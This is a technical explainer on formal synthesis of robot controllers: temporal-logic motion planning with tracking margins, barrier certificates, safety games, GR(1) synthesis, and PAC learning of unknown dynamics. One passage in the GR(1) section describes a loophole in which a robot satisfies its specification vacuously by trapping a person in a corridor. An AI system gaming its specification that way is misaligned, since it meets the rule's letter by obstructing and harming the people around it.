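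The 2 in 2·v_max stands for two units of time, and the designer can choose the unit. If the unit is half a second instead of a second, the theorem limits the 0.5 m/s robot's error to at most 0.5 m, but the robot now needs an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². In general, for α = 1, the smallest error bound the theorem can guarantee is 3·v_max²/u_max, which is six times the distance the robot needs to brake from v_max to a stop.

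### Adding a margin to the map

The robot may still move onto the carpet even if the stand-in's path avoids it. The planner therefore works on an altered map, with a margin δ slightly larger than 2·v_max. Regions that the robot must visit shrink by δ, regions that it must avoid grow by δ, and the outer walls move inwards by δ. The *δ-contraction* of a region is the set of points whose surrounding disc of radius δ lies entirely in the region. Avoiding a region means staying in its complement, and contracting the complement enlarges the region. Enlarging a polygon this way rounds its corners, so the method moves the straight edges outwards instead. The resulting forbidden region is slightly larger than the rounded one, so the plan is still safe.

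Written without the arrow, the carpet rule is G(¬wet ∨ (¬carpet W dryer)). On the altered map, the stand-in must either stay at least δ away from the wet room, or stay at least δ away from the carpet until it is at least δ inside the dryer's area. A stand-in that passes within δ of the wet room counts as possibly wet, and one that goes less than δ into the dryer's area does not count as dry.

The central theorem is that if the stand-in satisfies the rule on the altered map, and the robot always stays less than δ away from the stand-in, then the robot satisfies the original rule on the original map. The proof starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works up. If the stand-in is in a shrunken region, the disc around it lies in the original region, and so does the robot. If p U q holds for the stand-in because q holds at time t and p holds until then, the same t works for the robot.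 The other operators are similar, except that a "not" in front of a larger formula would reverse the implication, so the method first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to single regions.

### Planning over the cells

Fainekos and colleagues' main example is a workspace about 100 units wide and 60 high with four regions. The robot starts in region 1, must visit regions 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and must then return to region 1 and stay there, avoiding regions 2 and 3 on the way back. With a margin just over 1, the altered map splits into 40 convex cells with 73 shared edges. All points in a cell have the same labels, so the finite model keeps all the information the rule refers to.

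This rule requires progress, which a safety automaton cannot express, so the planner uses a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite trace if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The example's automaton has five states, one of them accepting, and 13 transitions. Its product with the floor has 205 states, five for each of the 40 cells and five for an artificial starting state. The automaton may be nondeterministic because the planner needs only one accepting run and there are no probabilities to preserve.

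The planner searches for a shortest path to an accepting state and then for a shortest path from that state back to itself. The resulting infinite plan follows the first path once and then repeats the second forever. In the example, the first path takes the robot through 22 moves and back to its starting cell, and the second keeps it there.

A pure safety rule needs no such loop condition. Any infinite path that avoids the bad state satisfies the rule, so the finite safety automaton is enough.

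### Driving from cell to cell

Two kinds of controller turn the plan into motion. A *reachability controller* moves the stand-in from anywhere in a cell to the chosen edge in finite time and keeps it in the cell until then. A *cell invariant controller* moves it towards the centre of a cell and keeps it inside. If the plan ends in a loop through several cells, the stand-in must come close to the centre of one of them on every lap. This rules out *Zeno behaviour*, in which the stand-in would cross infinitely many edges in a finite time, for example by circling ever more tightly around a shared corner.

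Together, these steps give the main result that the robot satisfies the original rule from every position in the starting region if δ > 2·v_max and it has enough acceleration.

In the simulation of the four-region task, v_max is 0.5 and α is 100, so the robot needs an acceleration of at least 0.5475. The robot's path and the stand-in's path almost coincide on the map. A second simulation raises v_max to 3 and has the robot patrol two regions forever while avoiding a fixed obstacle, which the map represents as a hole. The margin in this simulation exceeds 6 units. The paper includes no trial on a physical robot.

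### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a robot that moves in a plane according to ẍ = u. It assumes that the controller has the robot's exact position and velocity, that the motors deliver the acceleration it commands, that the map is correct, and that nothing on the floor moves. The equation does not describe a car, which cannot accelerate sideways. Fainekos and colleagues left such vehicles, and motion in three dimensions, to future work. Belta and colleagues had already covered unicycles, which can only roll forwards and turn, but their model set the speeds directly and so left out momentum. Robots that must react to what they sense need a different kind of plan, such as the one in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* by Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009).

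A designer can allow for some differences between the robot and its model by using a larger margin. The equation treats the robot as a point, so a round robot with a radius of 0.3 m needs 0.3 m more clearance from obstacles. A larger margin can also account for wind or imprecise motors if the designer can prove a bound on how far they push the robot from its modeled position. Without such a bound, the theorem gives no guarantee.

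### Tasks lost to the margin

For a velocity-controlled robot on a connected floor, planning fails only if the formula contradicts itself or the floor's layout makes the task impossible. Fainekos and colleagues state that only the first can cause failure, but "Reach the office and never enter the corridor" is consistent and still has no solution if the corridor is the only way to the office.

With momentum, the margin can cause the failure. Suppose the only way to the office is a corridor 1.5 m wide, and the stand-in's top speed is 0.5 m/s. The stand-in must keep more than 1 m away from each wall, so the corridor vanishes from the altered map and the planner finds no path. A robot that steered carefully could drive straight through. The table shows how quickly the requirements grow for α = 1, with time in seconds:

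| Top speed of stand-in (m/s) | Margin must exceed (m) | Corridor must be wider than (m) | Acceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 4.5 |

Lowering the top speed to 0.3 m/s reopens the corridor but slows the mission. When synthesis fails on an exact finite model, no policy can satisfy the rule, but a failure on the altered map proves only that this method can't find a plan at this speed.

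### Too many dimensions

Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 cells for a position in the plane and 10,000 for position and velocity together. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six angular velocities, which makes 10¹² cells. This is state explosion again, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the number of states does with the number of yes-or-no variables.

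Marius Kloetzer and Calin Belta's 2006 method can solve the problem in the 2009 paper, but it divides the four-dimensional space into cells. Fainekos and colleagues argue that planning for a two-dimensional stand-in avoids the resulting growth in the number of cells. This works only if the rule mentions nothing but positions. A rule such as "drive slowly near the stairs" refers to the robot's actual velocity, which the altered map does not show. The stand-in for a six-joint arm would also still have six dimensions, or a million cells at ten intervals per axis.

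*Sampling-based Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi, 2010) uses the finite model only to guide the search. A high-level planner generates sequences of cells, and a low-level planner samples motions of the robot's physical model that follow them. The high-level planner then uses information about the space from this sampling to choose the next sequence. Any motion found respects the physical model, so the cells no longer need their own proven controllers. But sampling is not exhaustive, so an unsuccessful search does not show that the task is impossible.

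In 2025, researchers still commonly complained that fine grids require too much computation. In *Spatiotemporal Tubes Based Controller Synthesis Against Omega-Regular Specifications for Unknown Systems*, Bayezeed, Das and Jagtap (2025) note that the number of states grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes the approach impractical for real-time control of complex systems. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in the field from discrete abstractions to numerical methods that scale better.

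### Certificate functions

One alternative to cells is a function on the whole continuous state space whose properties prove the system safe. For a fixed controller, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, define a *barrier certificate* as a smooth function B that meets three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B > 0 at every unsafe state.
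- B is decreasing over time wherever B = 0.

B would have to rise through zero on any path from an initial state to an unsafe one, and the third condition rules that out. The certificates for Markov chains work similarly, but they assign a number to each state in a finite list.

The tracking proof already contains such a function. Put the robot on a straight track, park the stand-in at position 0, and take α = 1, so that the robot's acceleration is −x/2 − y, where y is its velocity. The robot starts at rest no more than 1 m from the stand-in, and there are walls 2.5 m away on either side. Let

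B(x, y) = x² + (x + 2y)² − 4,

which is Q minus 4. At the start, B = 2x² − 4, which is at most −2. At a wall, B is at least 2.5² − 4 = 2.25, whatever the robot's speed. Where B = 0, it changes at the rate −Q = −4. The robot therefore never hits a wall, and the proof needed no grid of positions and speeds.

Finding B is the difficult part. One older technique fixes the shape of a polynomial and uses an optimiser to find the coefficients, but it works only for polynomial dynamics, and Edwards and colleagues warn that numerical errors can make its results unsound. They instead train a neural network as a candidate for B, and can train a second network as the controller at the same time. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers have a solution, then searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the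 certificate is valid regardless of how the network was produced.

That last step is essential because, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, training checks the conditions only on a finite sample, so a learned function may fail between the sampled states. The set of networks may also contain no valid certificate. The survey lists as an advantage that certificate methods do not need an explicit model of the system. This holds for training on recorded motions, but the solver needs the equations of motion to check whether B is decreasing.

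Certificates also cover fewer kinds of rule. According to the survey, they typically prove that a system stays within a set or settles at a target. The carpet rule fits neither kind because it depends on where the robot has been, so a certificate for it would have to depend on the automaton's state as well as the robot's.

### Tubes for automaton rules

Bayezeed and colleagues combine automata with continuous control without dividing the space into cells. Their method picks an accepting path through a Büchi automaton and splits it into overlapping triples of consecutive states. Each triple becomes a simpler task of getting from one region to another while avoiding everything the automaton forbids in between. For each task, the method builds a *tube*, which is a box in position space whose sides move over time. The box begins inside the starting region, later lies inside the target, and never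 touches a forbidden region.

The controller only has to keep the robot inside the moving box. In each dimension, it computes a number e that is 0 in the middle of the box and −1 or 1 at its sides. It then pushes back with a strength that grows with ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)). The controller does not use the equations of motion, but the proof assumes that they are reasonably smooth, that disturbances are bounded, and that the direction in which the inputs act is known. In simulations, a two-joint arm moved back and forth between two targets around an obstacle, and a three-wheeled robot collected objects from two places and delivered them to a third.

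The logarithm tends to infinity at the sides of the box, so the controller may command more force than any motor can supply. Bayezeed and colleagues leave limits on the input to future work. The 2009 method, by contrast, requires the exact equation ẍ = u, but its condition on u_max ensures that the robot can always carry out the controller's commands.

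## Controllers that must withstand any environment, from 2006

The motion plans of Fainekos and colleagues fix the robot's route before it sets off, which works because nothing else on the floor moves. If a person also walks about the building, and the robot must never be in the corridor at the same time as the person, a fixed plan is no longer safe. A plan such as "cross the corridor on move 12" breaks the rule if the person is there on move 12, and the same problem arises for any other move. The robot needs a policy that depends on the person's position, and a proof of safety has to cover every route the person might take.

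Computer scientists treat this as a *game* between a controller, which picks the robot's actions, and an *environment*, which picks everything else, such as where people walk, when the wind blows and which parts fail. A controller that keeps its rule against the worst possible opponent also keeps it when the environment isn't hostile, as with people who ignore the robot. The game requires only a list of the moves open to the environment in each state, not their probabilities. The equations for the safest policy in an MDP took a minimum over actions and an average over outcomes, and a game replaces the average with a maximum.

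Whether a safe policy exists can depend on who moves first. Suppose a robot and a person each go through one of two doors and must not pick the same one. If the robot sees the person's choice first, it can take the other door, but if it must choose first, it has no safe policy, because the person may follow it through either door. In the 2009 paper by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the robot senses first and then acts. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) has the controller move first, so its action must be safe against every reply.

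### Supervisory control, the forerunner

Control engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, described a process, such as a production line, by the sequences of events it can generate. A *supervisor* watches the events and disables some of them to keep the process within a set of legal sequences. It can disable *controllable* events, such as starting a machine, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown, and it cannot force any event to happen (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*).

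Let K be the set of legal sequences together with all their beginnings, L the set of sequences the process can generate, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K,

which means that no uncontrollable event ever takes the process from a legal sequence to an illegal one.

Raman and colleagues give an example with two robots and a buffer that holds one item. The first robot fills the buffer, the second empties it, and the first must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. The first robot might pick up an item while the buffer is full, since the second can empty it in the next step. If the second robot breaks down at that moment, meeting the deadline depends on how soon somebody repairs it, so the specification fails the test. A supervisor can then enforce only the largest part of the specification that passes, which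 here lets the first robot pick up an item only when the buffer is empty.

Finding this largest part takes time polynomial in the number of states. But Ramadge and Wonham warn of state explosion here too in their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, because the number of states can be exponential in the number of component processes.

### Deleting the losing states

In a *safety game*, the controller wins if the run never leaves a given set of safe states. For a rule that depends on history, such as the carpet rule, the players move through the product, and a state is safe if the automaton has not reached its bad state. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) obtains such a game from a temporal-logic formula by first building a deterministic automaton for the bad prefixes.

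The standard algorithm repeatedly deletes states:

1. Let W₀ be the set of all safe states.
2. Let Wᵢ₊₁ contain each state in Wᵢ where the controller has an action that leads back into Wᵢ whatever the environment does.
3. Stop when a round deletes nothing.

The remaining states form the *winning region*, the set of all states from which the controller can stay safe forever. With N states, the algorithm takes at most N + 1 rounds, since every round but the last deletes at least one state.

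If the environment decides where each of the wet-room robot's moves ends, the first round deletes the wet room, because driving and creeping can both end in a slip. The second round deletes the hall if the robot has to leave it, because the robot may end up in the wet room, but the hall stays in the winning region if the robot can wait there. The winning region contains exactly the states from which some policy has a violation probability of 0, so an MDP is a better model for a designer who can tolerate a small risk.

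### A car near a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues' car has to brake long before it reaches the cliff, and solving a safety game determines how early. Suppose in each step the controller either keeps the car's speed or cuts it by 1. The car then moves forward by its new speed, and the environment may push it 1 unit further while it moves. A car at speed 0 stays where it is. The car is safe while it is at least 1 unit from the edge.

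The table gives the smallest distance at which each speed is still in the set after each round:

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

In the last row, a car at speed 4 that brakes moves 3 units, or 4 with a push. It needs a distance of at least 5 to have at least 1 unit left, so round 1 deletes the smaller distances. Braking reduces the car's speed to 3, and round 1 also raises the minimum distance for speed 3 to 4. Round 2 therefore raises the minimum for speed 4 to 4 + 4 = 8. It also raises the minimum for speed 3 to 6, so round 3 raises the minimum for speed 4 to 4 + 6 = 10. A fourth round changes nothing.

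Without pushes, the car would travel 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units before stopping, so a distance of 7 would be enough. In general, a car at speed v ≥ 1 needs v(v + 1)/2 units with pushes and v(v − 1)/2 + 1 without them. The difference is v − 1, one unit for each step in which the braking car still moves.

*GenSys* (2021) includes a proof that after i rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe for at least i steps. For example, the state with speed 4 and distance 9 stays in the set for two rounds, because if the car brakes and the environment pushes every time, the distance falls to 5, then 2, then 0.

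Once the winning region is known, the controller needs no further planning and may take any action that keeps the car in the region whatever the environment does. At speed 4 and distance 15, it may keep its speed, because the car moves at most 5 units and still has 10 left. At distance 14, it must brake. The choice depends only on the current state, and *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) confirms that such memoryless strategies are enough for every safety game. Shields for learning agents use the same region to determine which actions to block.

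Finite safety games are also *determined*, meaning that from every state, one of the players has a winning strategy. *AbsSynthe* (2014) uses this to run the algorithm in the other direction. It starts from the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the game into them. If the resulting set includes the initial state, no controller can guarantee safety.

### Large and infinite games

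All the tools in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) solved games symbolically, but some shortcuts from model checking don't work for games. A model checker can compute the successors of two sets separately and combine the results. This fails in a game because a controller may be able to force the next state into the union of two sets without being able to force it into either one. For example, if a car at speed 4 and distance 15 brakes, the environment decides whether it ends up at distance 11 or 12, so the controller can guarantee only that it will be at one of the two.

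In a game with infinitely many states, the deletion may never end. If the car has no top speed, each round raises the required distance for some higher speed, even though the formula v(v + 1)/2 gives the final distances exactly. *GenSys* represents infinite sets of states as logical formulas. Its procedure may not stop, but if it does, it returns the exact winning region.

### Assumptions about the environment

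Few useful tasks are possible if the environment can do anything. For example, a robot cannot be guaranteed to cross a corridor if a person may stand in it forever. Engineers therefore write *assume-guarantee* specifications of the form φₑ → φₛ, which require the system to satisfy the guarantee φₛ if the environment satisfies the assumption φₑ.

Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar found an efficient algorithm for a large class of such specifications in 2006. The class is *Generalized Reactivity(1)*, or GR(1). Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give the full account. Each side of the specification has three parts:

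- a condition on the initial state,
- rules that limit what may happen in each step,
- goals that must come true infinitely often.

The goals combine into a formula

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ),

where GF p means that p holds again and again. For the robot, p₁ might be "the corridor is empty" and q₁ "the robot is at the loading dock".

Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a lift. The environment presses the buttons, and a request stays active until the lift arrives. The lift moves at most one floor at a time and goes up only if somebody has pressed a button. It must answer every request and return to the first floor when there are none. With ten floors, there are 10 positions and 2¹⁰ patterns of active buttons, or 10,240 combinations.

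For each of the n goals, the algorithm computes the states from which the controller can force a visit in one step, two steps and so on. It also finds states where the controller can hold the game while one of the assumptions p₁, …, pₘ stays false. The finished controller moves towards the current goal, switches to the next one when it arrives, and returns to the first after the last. Its only extra memory is the number of the current goal. If the controller never reaches its current goal, the environment has broken an assumption.

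An implication is also true when its left side is false, which creates a loophole. The robot could park in the doorway and trap the person in the corridor. The corridor would then never be empty again, so the formula would no longer require the robot to visit the loading dock. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can satisfy its formula by preventing the environment from meeting its goals.

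The rules about single steps matter more for safety, and Bloem and colleagues treat them more strictly. The controller must obey its own step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. This rules out a case that a plain implication allows, in which the controller breaks a safety rule first and is excused because the environment breaks one later.

### What synthesis costs

The GR(1) algorithm takes at most on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states in the game. A direct implementation has a factor of N³ instead, which is the bound Kress-Gazit and colleagues quote, and reusing intermediate results reduces it to N². But N is subject to state explosion. If the specification has no goals, the deletion algorithm for safety games is enough.

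Deciding whether a controller exists for an LTL specification is, in general, *2EXPTIME-complete*. An algorithm can decide this in time doubly exponential in a polynomial of the formula's length, and every algorithm needs doubly exponential time on some formulas. This made synthesis look hopeless for years, and Bloem and colleagues write that it discouraged many practitioners from trying. Their examples include a controller for a widely used type of on-chip bus, which they present as one of the first realistic industrial designs in the field.

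The lower bound for LTL synthesis follows from a theorem that some problems solvable in doubly exponential time cannot be solved substantially faster, so unlike many lower bounds in computer science, it does not depend on an unproven conjecture. One popular conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires time exponential in its number of variables n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that week in *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but the refutation does not affect the lower bound for LTL synthesis.

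GR(1) avoids this bound by excluding some formulas. It cannot express FG p, the requirement that p eventually becomes true and stays true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that most of the robot tasks they encountered still fit the format. In 2023, Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues extended the approach to tasks that end by combining GR(1) assumptions about the environment with goals in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences. They then added safety conditions for both players.

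*Receding horizon temporal logic planning for dynamical systems* (2009) makes synthesis easier by splitting one large problem into a set of smaller ones. A continuous controller carries out the resulting plan.

### Robots that react to what they sense

Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied GR(1) to mobile robots. Their method divides the floor into polygonal cells, as in the earlier work on motion planning, and represents each sensor by a yes-or-no variable that the environment controls. In one example, a robot searches four of twelve regions for a fish called Nemo. When it sees him, it must stay where it is and turn on its camera. When he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. The specification assumes that the sensor reading can change only in those four regions.

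The resulting controller is an automaton that reads the sensors and chooses the next cell. A continuous controller then drives the robot there. The robot keeps reading its sensors between cells, so it can change direction before it arrives, whereas the group's 2007 version reacted only when the robot entered a new cell.

In a larger example with 35 regions, the robot leads dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places while following ten further rules. An ordinary desktop computer could build an automaton with a few hundred states in a few seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour. The guarantee depends on perfect sensors, a known floor plan and a controller that sets the robot's velocity directly.

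### Fingers as players in a game

In *Towards formal synthesis of reactive controllers for dexterous robotic manipulation*, Chinchali and colleagues (2012) applied the game to a robot's hand instead of a building. In *finger gaiting*, the fingers turn an object until their joints reach a limit, and then some fingers must let go and take a new hold. According to the paper, existing planners were slow, offered no formal guarantee of correctness and generally did not react to changes in the object's shape.

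The paper treats the gait as a game between a finger controller and an environment that disturbs the object. LTL formulas specify what the hand must do in the game. At a lower level, *control primitives*, which are ready-made motion routines, move the fingers continuously. The guarantee requires both a winning strategy and primitives that produce the changes modeled in the game.

A hypothetical hand that turns a disc with three fingers shows why the disturbances matter. Each finger can travel 4 units before it reaches its joint limit. In each step, the controller lifts one finger and returns it to the start of its range while the other two hold and turn the disc. Each holding finger uses up 1 unit of travel, or 2 if the environment jolts the disc. The controller loses if a holding finger would have to go past its limit.

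A state records how much travel each of the three fingers has left, from 0 to 4 units, so there are 5³ = 125 states. The first round of deletion leaves 81 states, the second leaves 49, and further rounds delete none. These 49 are the winning states: one finger has its full 4 units left, another has at least 2, and the third can have any amount, including none.

A hand whose fingers have 4, 2 and 0 units of travel left is therefore safe, whereas one with 3, 3 and 3 is not, although it has more travel left in total. From 3, 3, 3, the controller lifts one finger, and a jolt leaves the other two with 1 unit each. It can lift only one of those in the next step, and another jolt takes the other past its limit. From 4, 2, 0, it lifts the finger with no travel left, and a jolt returns the hand to 4, 2 and 0 in a different order. A safe gait staggers the fingers so that they don't run out of travel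 at the same time. If jolts were impossible, 3, 3, 3 would also be safe, so a planner that ignored them could accept a position from which the hand may drop the disc.

Chinchali and colleagues tested their synthesised controller in simulations of manipulation in a plane. Their primitives deal with *kinematics*, the geometry of motion without its forces, so solving a game about positions does not show whether the fingers press hard enough to hold a real object. Simulation was the norm in this field. Livingston (2016), in *Incremental Control Synthesis for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications*, complained of "very few meaningful physical experiments" and of methods that assume simple dynamics, reliable motors or perfect knowledge of the robot's position.

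### When an assumption fails

Once the environment breaks its step rules, a GR(1) specification no longer constrains the controller, and in Bloem and colleagues' construction the next output may be arbitrary. If Nemo appears in a region where the specification says he cannot, Kress-Gazit and colleagues' automaton has no matching transition and the program stops with an error. The same is likely to happen if someone carries the robot into another room.

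Stopping the program may be harmless for a slow robot, but the car near the cliff would keep rolling. Suppose it brakes from speed 4 at distance 10 and receives a push of 2 units instead of the permitted 1. It is now at speed 3 and distance 5, one unit short of the winning region. The guarantee no longer holds, but if the car brakes again and no push comes, it returns to the region at speed 2 and distance 3. An engineer who wants the controller to keep braking in such cases has to design that behaviour separately, since the proof does not require it.

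A designer can allow for larger disturbances from the start, but this reduces performance. A car designed for pushes of 2 units has to brake earlier every time. If the range of assumed disturbances is too broad, there may be no controller that meets the specification.

Livingston repairs the controller when the rules of the game change, for example when a route becomes blocked. An annotation on each state of the strategy helps the algorithm find the part affected by the change. The algorithm replaces that part by solving a reachability game, which is computationally easier than a GR(1) game, and the proofs show that the patched strategy wins under the new rules. Similar methods add or remove goals. Livingston tested them in numerical experiments on grid worlds and random graphs. The new guarantee begins only after the robot has detected the change and finished the repair, so it does not rule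 out a collision before then.

### When no controller exists

A specification is *unrealizable* if no controller can satisfy it against every permitted environment. Contradictory formulas and impossible floor plans can cause this, as they can for a fixed plan, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues also list tasks that the environment can prevent. Their herding robot first had three rules: start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse, start herding any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and never herd a dog and a cat together. These rules conflict only if a dog and a cat appear at the same moment, which a tester could easily miss. The algorithm produced no controller until the cat rule included an exception for dogs.

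If the fault isn't a simple mistake in the rules, the designer has to require less of the robot or assume more about the environment. Supervisory control offers a systematic way to require less. Raman and colleagues check before training whether a learning agent can obey its constraints despite uncontrollable events. If it can't, the designer can use the largest enforceable part of the behavior they allow. This still meets the original safety standard, but it may forbid so much that the task becomes pointless.

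*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* presents an algorithm that constructs assumptions each agent in a shared space may make about the others, so that goals no agent could guarantee alone become achievable. The goals must be achievable if all the agents cooperate. Even then, GR(1) assumptions are sometimes not enough, because the goals can depend on each other in a circle, with each agent waiting for another to move first. The paper breaks such circles with *nested games*, in which some assumptions apply only under certain conditions.

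This takes time polynomial in the number of states and linear in the number of recurring goals. When the other agents are robots, engineers can build them to fulfil the assumptions made about them. They can't ensure that pedestrians keep clearing a corridor, even though an algorithm can produce that assumption just as easily.

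## Learning the unknown part of the model, from 2012

Modeling the environment as a hostile opponent in a game ignores data on how it behaves, such as records of when pedestrians clear a corridor. If the environment follows a pattern, a robot that learns it may complete tasks that no controller could guarantee against the worst opponent. The proof then depends on a model learned partly from a finite number of observations. Two methods published between 2012 and 2014 deal with this differently. One guarantees an optimal policy once learning is complete, and the other limits how long learning takes.

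### Barriers that follow a pattern

In *Temporal Logic Robot Control based on Automata Learning of Environmental Dynamics*, Chen, Tůmová and colleagues (2013) study a robot in a building whose regions lie behind barriers. The robot must service a certain request repeatedly, minimising the expected time between services, while obeying further temporal-logic rules. The designer has a finite model of the robot's movements, but the barriers' behaviour is unknown and changes randomly.

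The robot therefore learns an automaton for the barriers from the sequences it observes. Chen (2013), in *Formal synthesis of control and communication schemes*, traces the learning methods to theoretical linguistics. A hypothetical barrier that repeats the cycle open, open, closed shows why the robot needs an automaton and not just a table of frequencies. After seeing the barrier open, a robot that remembers only the last observation finds it open next time in half of all cases, as if somebody were tossing a coin. A robot that remembers the last two observations can predict every move:

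| Last two observations | Next observation |
|---|---|
| closed, open | open |
| open, open | closed |
| open, closed | open |

The states of the learned automaton store this kind of memory. Chen and colleagues treat the mission as a temporal-logic game and use an automata-based method to compute the robot's policy. They prove that the policy converges to an optimal one when the robot has fully learned the patterns. In their experiment, a ground vehicle carried out a mission among such barriers with help from an aerial vehicle. Chen's thesis extends the method to several robots and uses approximate dynamic programming to reduce computing time.

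The theorem does not bound the time needed to complete learning. A barrier that has repeated its cycle a hundred times may still stay shut on the next round. Fu and Topcu, whose own method the next few pages describe, object that the earlier version by Chen, Tůmová and Belta (2012), *LTL Robot Motion Control based on Automata Learning of Environmental Dynamics*, needs infinite experience to identify the model.

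### Probably approximately correct policies

A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee holds after a finite number of samples, but it allows two tolerances. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984. For a control policy, the tolerance ε limits how far its probability of satisfying the specification may fall below the best achievable by any policy. The tolerance δ limits the probability that learning fails because the samples were misleading. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, learning produces a policy within 0.01 of the best at least 95% of the time.

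Such a policy is not necessarily safe. If the best possible policy breaks the rule in 4% of runs, a PAC policy may break it in 5%.

In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) give an algorithm with this kind of guarantee for an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. The designer supplies the states, the actions, the labels and a deterministic automaton for the specification. The robot always knows its current state, and it estimates the transition probabilities from how often each action leads to each next state.

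As in model checking, the algorithm builds the product of the MDP and the automaton, but it uses the estimated probabilities instead of the true ones. For a safety specification, the robot succeeds once it reaches a group of states where it can remain forever without the automaton entering its bad state. For the wet-room robot, the dry carpet is such a group.

### How the robot explores

The algorithm divides the MDP's states into *known* and *unknown*. A state becomes known once the robot has tried every action there often enough for accurate estimates. The planner merges the unknown states into a single artificial state, counts arrival there as a success, and computes the policy with the highest probability of success within T steps.

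This optimism makes the robot explore without a separate instruction. Every policy looks at least as good in the merged model as it is in reality, because any run that enters an unknown state counts as a success. If the chosen policy is in fact worse than the best one by more than some amount α, its apparent advantage must come from runs that enter unknown states. The robot then has a probability of at least α of visiting one within T steps and learning from it. The algorithm only needs a new policy when a state becomes known, so it replans at most once per state.

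The proof also has to show how errors in the estimates affect the policy. Suppose the MDP has N states and every estimate is within ε/(NT) of the true probability. In one step, the errors over the N possible next states add up to at most ε/T, so over T steps the probability of success changes by at most ε. This bound does not depend on the size of the automaton, because the automaton is deterministic and adds no random choices. A complicated rule therefore makes planning slower but does not by itself require more accurate estimates, although it may require a longer horizon T.

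The estimates can make the best policy look worse by up to ε and the chosen policy look better by up to ε. Stopping at T steps adds an error of up to another ε. By the theorem, the final policy is therefore within 3ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. A designer who wants a total tolerance of 0.01 runs the algorithm with ε = 0.01/3.

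### The horizon

T must be long enough that, from every state, the optimal policy's probability of success within T steps is within ε of its probability of ever succeeding. Fu and Topcu call the smallest such T the *mixing time*, and their algorithm takes an upper bound on it as an input.

With ε = 0.01, T = 8 steps is enough for the wet-room robot, because it seldom stays in the wet room for long. On the sticky floor, where the robot has a one-in-five-million chance of leaving at each step, T has to be nearly 20 million. The two floors have the same layout, so a designer who doesn't know the probabilities cannot determine T from the layout.

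Fu and Topcu suggest estimating an upper bound on the mixing time, or starting with T = 1 and gradually increasing T. But a robot that doesn't know the mixing time cannot detect when T has exceeded it.

### Two examples with numbers

In the first example, an MDP with eight states and two actions, the robot must visit one particular state again and again. Even the optimal policy succeeds with a probability of only 0.22445 from the initial state. With δ = 0.05 and T = 15, Fu and Topcu report these results:

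| Total tolerance | Steps until all states were known | Success probability of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55,321 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 136,403 | 0.22445 |
| 0.01 | 274,968 | 0.22445 |

In the last row, the policy was already optimal after 204,468 steps, and the robot used the remaining 70,500 steps to collect enough evidence to stop. In the first row, the policy picks the wrong action in one state, and the resulting loss is 0.00445, less than a tenth of the permitted error.

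These step counts are probably far too low for the guarantee to hold. The half-width of a confidence interval is a constant times the standard deviation of the estimate, but Fu and Topcu's definition of a known state multiplies the constant by the variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is much smaller here. In this example, each estimate should be within about 0.00003 of the true value. A transition with probability 0.5 passes the published test after about 17,600 tries, when the half-width is still 0.007. Passing the correct test would take more than a billion tries. The counts in the table fit the published test because they grow in proportion to 1/ε, whereas halving a confidence interval takes four times as many samples. With the correct test, the number of steps is still polynomial but hardly practical for a real robot.

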